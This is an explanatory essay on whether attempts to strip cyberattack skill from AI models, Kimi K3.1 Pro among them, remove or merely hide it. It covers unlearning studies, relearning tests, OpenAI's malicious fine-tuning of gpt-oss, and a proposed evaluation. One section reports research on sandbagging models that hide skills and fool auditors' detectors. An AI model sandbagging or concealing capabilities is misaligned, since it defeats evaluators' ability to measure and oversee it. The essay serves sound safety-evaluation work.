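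A commercial developer has an obvious reason not to publish an unreduced version, because attackers would use it. That is a much weaker reason to withhold it from AISI or CAISI. AISI has already tested Mythos Preview, which is almost certainly more dangerous than an unreduced Opus 4.7 would be. An evaluator also wouldn't need the weights, since it could send its tasks to a copy on the developer's servers.

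Anthropic may not have a suitable version to share. It saves snapshots of its models at various points in training, so one from before the experiment could exist. But that snapshot would also lack the later training, so comparing it with the released Opus 4.7 would mix the effect of the experiment with the effects of that training. To produce a clean C₀, Anthropic would have to repeat the later training without the experiment, at considerable cost and for a model it has since replaced.

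## Whether the skill is gone or only hidden

Suppose Anthropic did train a second Opus 4.7 without the experiment to weaken its cybersecurity skills, and an outside evaluator found that the released model exploited fewer programs. The evaluator would know that the reduction worked during the test, but not whether the released model had lost the skill or still had it but didn't show it under ordinary prompts. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, this matters mainly if someone finds the right prompt or steals the weights. For a model with open weights, it affects how long the reduction lasts, because anyone with the hardware can train the model further.

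### Three depths of forgetting

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of research up to the middle of 2026, sort the results of unlearning into three levels:

- behavioural suppression, in which the model stops giving the unwanted answer to ordinary prompts but still has the knowledge;
- representation-level attenuation, in which the internal associations that produce the answer become weaker;
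- true forgetting, in which the model is equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted material.

Behavioural suppression, attenuation and true forgetting differ in how much a model can still reveal about a technique, such as arranging memory so that a bug in V8 overwrites something useful to an attacker. A model with behavioural suppression gives a wrong or empty answer when asked about the technique, but a reworded question may still bring out the correct one. After attenuation, rewording might produce only fragments. After true forgetting, no prompt can recover what the model read about the technique, although the model may be able to work out the technique again from V8's source code.

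The threat determines how deep the forgetting has to go. Behavioural suppression can be enough for copyrighted text, where the harm is that the model repeats it word for word. For hazardous knowledge, such as attack techniques, Shankar and colleagues consider true forgetting the minimum meaningful defence, and they conclude that none of the method families they reviewed achieves it. Gradient ascent, for example, moves the weights along a new path rather than reversing the original training, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

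The survey may even understate the problem for open models. The attacker it treats as most relevant knows the model's design and knows that the developer applied unlearning, but lacks full access to the model, whereas anyone who downloads published weights has it.

The definition of true forgetting also fits facts better than skills, because it depends on what the model read rather than what it can do. A model that never saw a security document meets the definition, yet it may still be able to write exploits if it learned most of what it needs from ordinary programming. For attack skill, it is more practical to ask how much further training the model would need to reach the level it would have had without the reduction.

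### Relearning as a measurement

To answer that question, researchers train the model on the forbidden subject and record how quickly its skill rises. They first choose a target, usually the score of a version without the reduction. Let T₁ be the amount of training the released model needs to reach the target, and T₀ the amount needed by a control, a similar model that never learned the subject. The ratio

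R = T₁ / T₀

then indicates where the skill was. If R is far below 1, the released model had a head start, so much of the skill was still there. If R is close to 1, the released model learns like one that was never taught, and the skill was absent as far as this test can show. R can also be above 1, in which case the developer has made the model harder to teach than an ignorant one.

The amount of training is usually measured in tokens or steps, but step counts are comparable only when each step covers the same amount of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, the biology experiment on data filtering, 10,000 steps covered 305 million tokens, or about 30,500 tokens per step. For reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks instead of reading text, the number of attempts and the computing time are better measures.

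Quick recovery doesn't prove that a skill was hidden unless the control is slower. Suppose a released model reaches the target after 2 million tokens. If the control needs 100 million, R is 0.02 and the skill was hidden. If the control also needs only 2 million, R is 1 and the skill was absent, but the reduction is just as easy to undo. This outcome is quite possible for hacking, because a model that programs very well may need little training to become a competent attacker. R therefore indicates whether the skill was gone, and T₁ measures how much protection the reduction gives.

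A low score on release day is a poor guide to either number. Li and colleagues, who developed gradient sealing, constructed a mathematical example of two models that give identical outputs on forbidden and ordinary questions, so no test that only asks them questions could tell them apart. Yet one step of the same training raises one model's forbidden skill more than the other's.

Li and colleagues found something similar in a real model. They started with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that had never seen certain facts about invented authors. They used some of those facts to apply four unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, to separate copies of the model. They then trained each copy on other facts about the same authors and measured how much of the correct answers it could reproduce. The NPO model's score rose from 0.112 to 0.326, and the RMU model's rose from 0.032 to 0.257. The RMU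 model gained slightly more (0.225 compared with 0.214), although it started with less than a third of the NPO model's score.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering is meant to produce an R near 1 by keeping the model from learning the dangerous subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether a developer could raise R further by training the model against the documents that a filter removes. They trained models from scratch on educational web pages, in four sizes from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, and used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject.

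A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the tokens were gone. They trained the model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which lowered the probability the model assigned to their text.

Glarou and Jaggi compared this with an unfiltered model, filtering alone, RMU applied to the filtered model after pretraining, and token filtering, which hides individual medical words from the model instead of removing whole documents. They then trained each model on medical research papers from PubMed until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model had. For each model, they used the training settings that reached this level with the fewest tokens, so that no model would look resistant only because the settings were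 poorly chosen.

The table gives the retraining needed, in millions of tokens.

| Model size | Filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05× |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07× |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53× |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36× |

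At the largest model size, a model treated with DETER needed over 20 times as much retraining as one that was only filtered, so R is about 20 with the filtered model as the control. RMU increased the retraining needed by less than 50%, and its advantage over filtering didn't grow with model size.

Before retraining, the RMU model appeared to have less medical knowledge than the DETER model. At the largest size, its loss on medical questions was 4.69 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 4.09 for DETER. Loss is higher when a model gives the right answer a lower probability. Yet the RMU model then needed about a fourteenth as much retraining as DETER did.

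Another of their experiments shows more clearly that scores at release can mislead. An optimiser, the program that updates the weights during training, keeps running averages of past corrections. DETER uses separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When the researchers made the two share averages in a 224-million-parameter model, the suppression looked far stronger, raising the loss on medical text by 25.23 instead of 8.11. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining, and the model ended up less resistant than the one with separate averages (2.47 times filtering, compared with 3.35). A developer who compared only the medical scores at release would therefore have picked the less resistant model. Sharing averages also raised the loss on biology text by 54.10, compared with 2.02 for separate averages.

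DETER's side effects were modest. At 1.03 billion parameters, its loss was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's on general text and 0.59 higher on questions about biology, the neighbouring subject. Filtering alone raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44.

The multiple of 20 is less protective than it sounds, because filtering alone left little to overcome. Two million tokens is roughly one and a half million words, or perhaps fifteen to twenty novels, and 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining. Every model in the study reached the target. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once and used a weaker suppression setting at the largest size, so the rise from 3 to 20 does not precisely measure how resistance grows with scale.

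Their target doesn't capture all of the remaining resistance. The two largest DETER models still did worse on medical questions than the filtered models after catching up on PubMed text. This was still true when the researchers extended the retraining to 0.08% of pretraining, though by then the token-filtered models did about as badly.

### What medicine leaves unknown about hacking

Glarou and Jaggi say that their results don't establish the same trend for dangerous capabilities or for other subjects, and hacking is a particularly doubtful case. They define the capability they want to suppress as one that a model can acquire only from data on that subject. That definition fits medical knowledge such as a drug's side effects, which nobody can deduce from general reading. It seems not to fit hacking, because Moonshot's K3.1 Pro improved greatly on K3 even after the company removed security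 material.

The retraining in the study also used only text. An attacker could instead have a model attempt tasks and train it using the scores, and DETER's resistance to retraining on medical papers is little evidence that it would resist this method. Predicting the next word of a paper is also different from producing a working exploit. A cyber version of the study would have to measure success at exploitation, which a 1-billion-parameter model probably couldn't achieve even without suppression.

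Side effects could be worse too. Exploit write-ups contain a lot of ordinary code and debugger output, so training a model against whole write-ups would also train it against that material. Glarou and Jaggi tried restricting suppression to the medical words in each document, which somewhat reduced the damage to biology but made the models less resistant. Security researchers would face the same trade-off between resistance and programming ability, and customers who buy a coding model will notice damage to programming much sooner than damage to biology.

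K3.1 Pro is about 2,700 times larger than the largest model in the study. DETER worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, but four sizes are too few to extend the trend to a model as large as K3.1 Pro.

A developer might not have to start suppression at the beginning of training. When the researchers started it 60% of the way through pretraining, the 521-million-parameter model needed 16.01 times as much retraining as the filtered one, compared with 13.53 times for an early start, but its loss on biology questions rose from 0.70 to 1.02. Even the late start came well before the end of pretraining, and the models had trained on filtered text throughout, so a company that builds on a finished base model, as Moonshot did with K3, can't apply the method in that form.

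### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can also measure how dangerous a model becomes after determined retraining, which avoids having to establish whether a skill is gone or only hidden. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and call the procedure malicious fine-tuning.

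OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on capture-the-flag cybersecurity puzzles in a coding environment, and trained it separately for biology. It then compared the fine-tuned versions with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous capabilities. The fine-tuned gpt-oss still did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level in both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

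This study and DETER measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi set a level of skill and measured how much effort it took to reach it, whereas Wallace and colleagues put in a large effort and measured the level they reached. That level includes any skills that were already hidden in gpt-oss as well as any it newly learned. If the level is low enough, a developer can publish the weights without knowing which skills were hidden and which were new.

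The reliability of this result depends on how strong the attack was. OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so its failure to raise gpt-oss above o3's level was good evidence in 2025. But people who downloaded gpt-oss can apply newer training methods and tools. Puzzles also leave out much of what real cyberattacks require, so training on them may not have brought out everything the model could do.

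The study doesn't show that anyone can durably remove cyber skill either. OpenAI had announced no such reduction in gpt-oss, so the result is most naturally explained by a general limit on the model's ability. It would be more informative to run the same procedure on a deliberately weakened model, especially if the developer also ran it on the original version. If the two models then scored equally, the reduction would not have survived the procedure.

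### When the model itself holds back

Relearning tests can also expose sandbagging. A low score alone doesn't distinguish a sandbagging model, which could do better, from a model whose developer has successfully reduced its skill, which can't do better even under good elicitation.

Knowing who caused a low score doesn't establish whether the skill remains. A developer could train a model to fail at exploits unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, and the skill would be as intact as in a sandbagging model.

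Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues built models of this kind to study detection. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), they trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden skills without it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough for full recovery, so the ratio R was very small. Training on one locked skill could also release others. When the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often recovered the skills too.

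AISI made the task harder by having one team hide the skills and another look for them, as Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). The red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. The blue team had to work out which ones, using the models' answers, their internal activity or further training.

The blue team couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Studying the models' answers failed because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Detectors that read the models' internal activity were more promising, but were misled by some of the behaviour the red team had trained in. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models to full performance. However, it sometimes improved the honest models too, so treating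 every improvement as proof of sandbagging would have raised false alarms.

A relearning test needs a control because of those false alarms. A model may improve after a little training because it was hiding a skill, or because it has just learned what form of answer the test expects. Only a comparison with a model known to be honest can distinguish these explanations. The experiments also used models trained to hide skills. A model that began to sandbag without such training might respond differently to attempts to expose it.

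Comparing versions of a model with and without a claimed reduction partly addresses the concern that the skill is only hidden. If both versions of K3.1 Pro tended to sandbag, both would probably score lower, so Moonshot's removal of security data is a much simpler explanation for the gap between their scores.

### How durable the reduction in Kimi K3.1 Pro is

Moonshot's launch post does not address retraining. According to Maier, its cybersecurity section explains where the company found security material and compares exploitation scores with and without that material. Those scores measure the model as Moonshot released it, not after someone else has trained it further.

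The removed skill is probably absent rather than hidden, because Moonshot left material out of training instead of teaching the skill and suppressing it afterwards. The released model probably never had the ability behind the 9.5-point gap between the two versions. In a narrow sense, it meets the survey's standard of true forgetting, because it was trained without the material in question. This holds only for the material that Moonshot removed, and what K3 had already learned about security could make the missing skill easier to recover.

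A skill that is gone can still be easy to restore with more training. The comparison version reached 90.5% because its training included the removed material, so the amount of that material gives a rough idea of how much somebody else would need, but Moonshot hasn't published that amount. The released model also already scores 81.0%, and slightly improving a model that is good at writing exploits is probably much easier than training one with little skill.

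Hardware is the main obstacle to restoring the skill for now. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 104 billion for each token. Training a model takes considerably more memory than running it, so few attackers could retrain K3.1 Pro on machines they own. But if just one group retrains it and publishes the weights, everybody else can download the model with the skill restored.

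Moonshot couldn't do much about that, because it can strengthen its next model but can't change the published copies of this one. Retraining those copies will also tend to get cheaper as hardware and methods improve.

Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that a researcher at DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, acknowledged at the World Internet Conference in November that open release could amplify AI's safety problems. The researcher said DeepSeek was exploring restrictions on some of its models' capabilities. If DeepSeek publishes the weights of a restricted model, the restrictions will need the same kind of test as Moonshot's.

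### A test that would settle the matter

The best time for a retraining test is before the weights are released. AISI and CAISI have shown that outsiders can test a model that early. NIST describes their joint assessment of K3 as covering a model whose weights were still due for release. K3.1 Pro's weights are already out, so a test can't affect their release, but it could still show how much the data removal achieved and whether it is worth repeating.

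The evaluator would need the released model and the version that scored 90.5%. It would train the released model on security tasks in a sealed environment and, at points fixed in advance, test how well the model exploits flaws that neither Moonshot nor this training had used. T₁ would be the amount of training the released model needs to match the 90.5% version's score on those flaws.

The test would need far more tasks than Moonshot's benchmark appears to have. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 81.0% and 90.5% requires about 210 independent tasks for each version. The evaluator should also repeat the retraining several times, because two runs can end at different scores by chance. Ordinary programming tests at each pause would show whether the retraining had damaged the model, which matters because an attacker gains little from restoring exploit skill if the model can no longer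 handle the rest of an attack.

The unreduced version should receive the same training. If it rises from 90.5% to 95% while the released model rises from 81.0% to 90.5%, the released model has closed about half of the gap, and the rest of its gain is new learning. Checking only whether the released model reached 90.5% would miss this.

The hardest part is arranging a good control. K3's weights are public, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), but K3 would probably learn exploitation more slowly than K3.1 Pro for reasons unrelated to hidden skill. It has had much less general training, and IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro also replaces some of K3's attention layers, which relate different pieces of the text to one another, with a design that needs less computation. Using K3 as the control would therefore make R too small and make K3.1 Pro's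 skill look more hidden than it is.

The right control would be a version of K3.1 Pro that was never trained on security material, even in pretraining. Training one at full size would be extremely expensive. Moonshot could instead train several smaller models with the same recipe, removing security material from every stage for some and only from the later stages for others, and compare how fast they learn exploitation. These models would have to be large enough to write some exploits, or the comparison would be meaningless.

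If the models filtered late regained the skill with far less training than those filtered from the start, the likely reason would be skill left over from pretraining. If both kinds needed about the same amount, the skill would be absent in both, and filtering the pretraining data would add little. The usefulness of the reduction would then depend on how much training it took to reverse. Whether the skill was hidden or absent matters little to a group that can restore it with a few thousand dollars of rented computing.

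An evaluator could publish the resources needed to recover the skill, the scores and the uncertainty while keeping the training tasks and settings private. Tencent has not yet released Hy4's weights and plans to publish a report on the model's safety tests with them, so it could commission such an evaluation before release.
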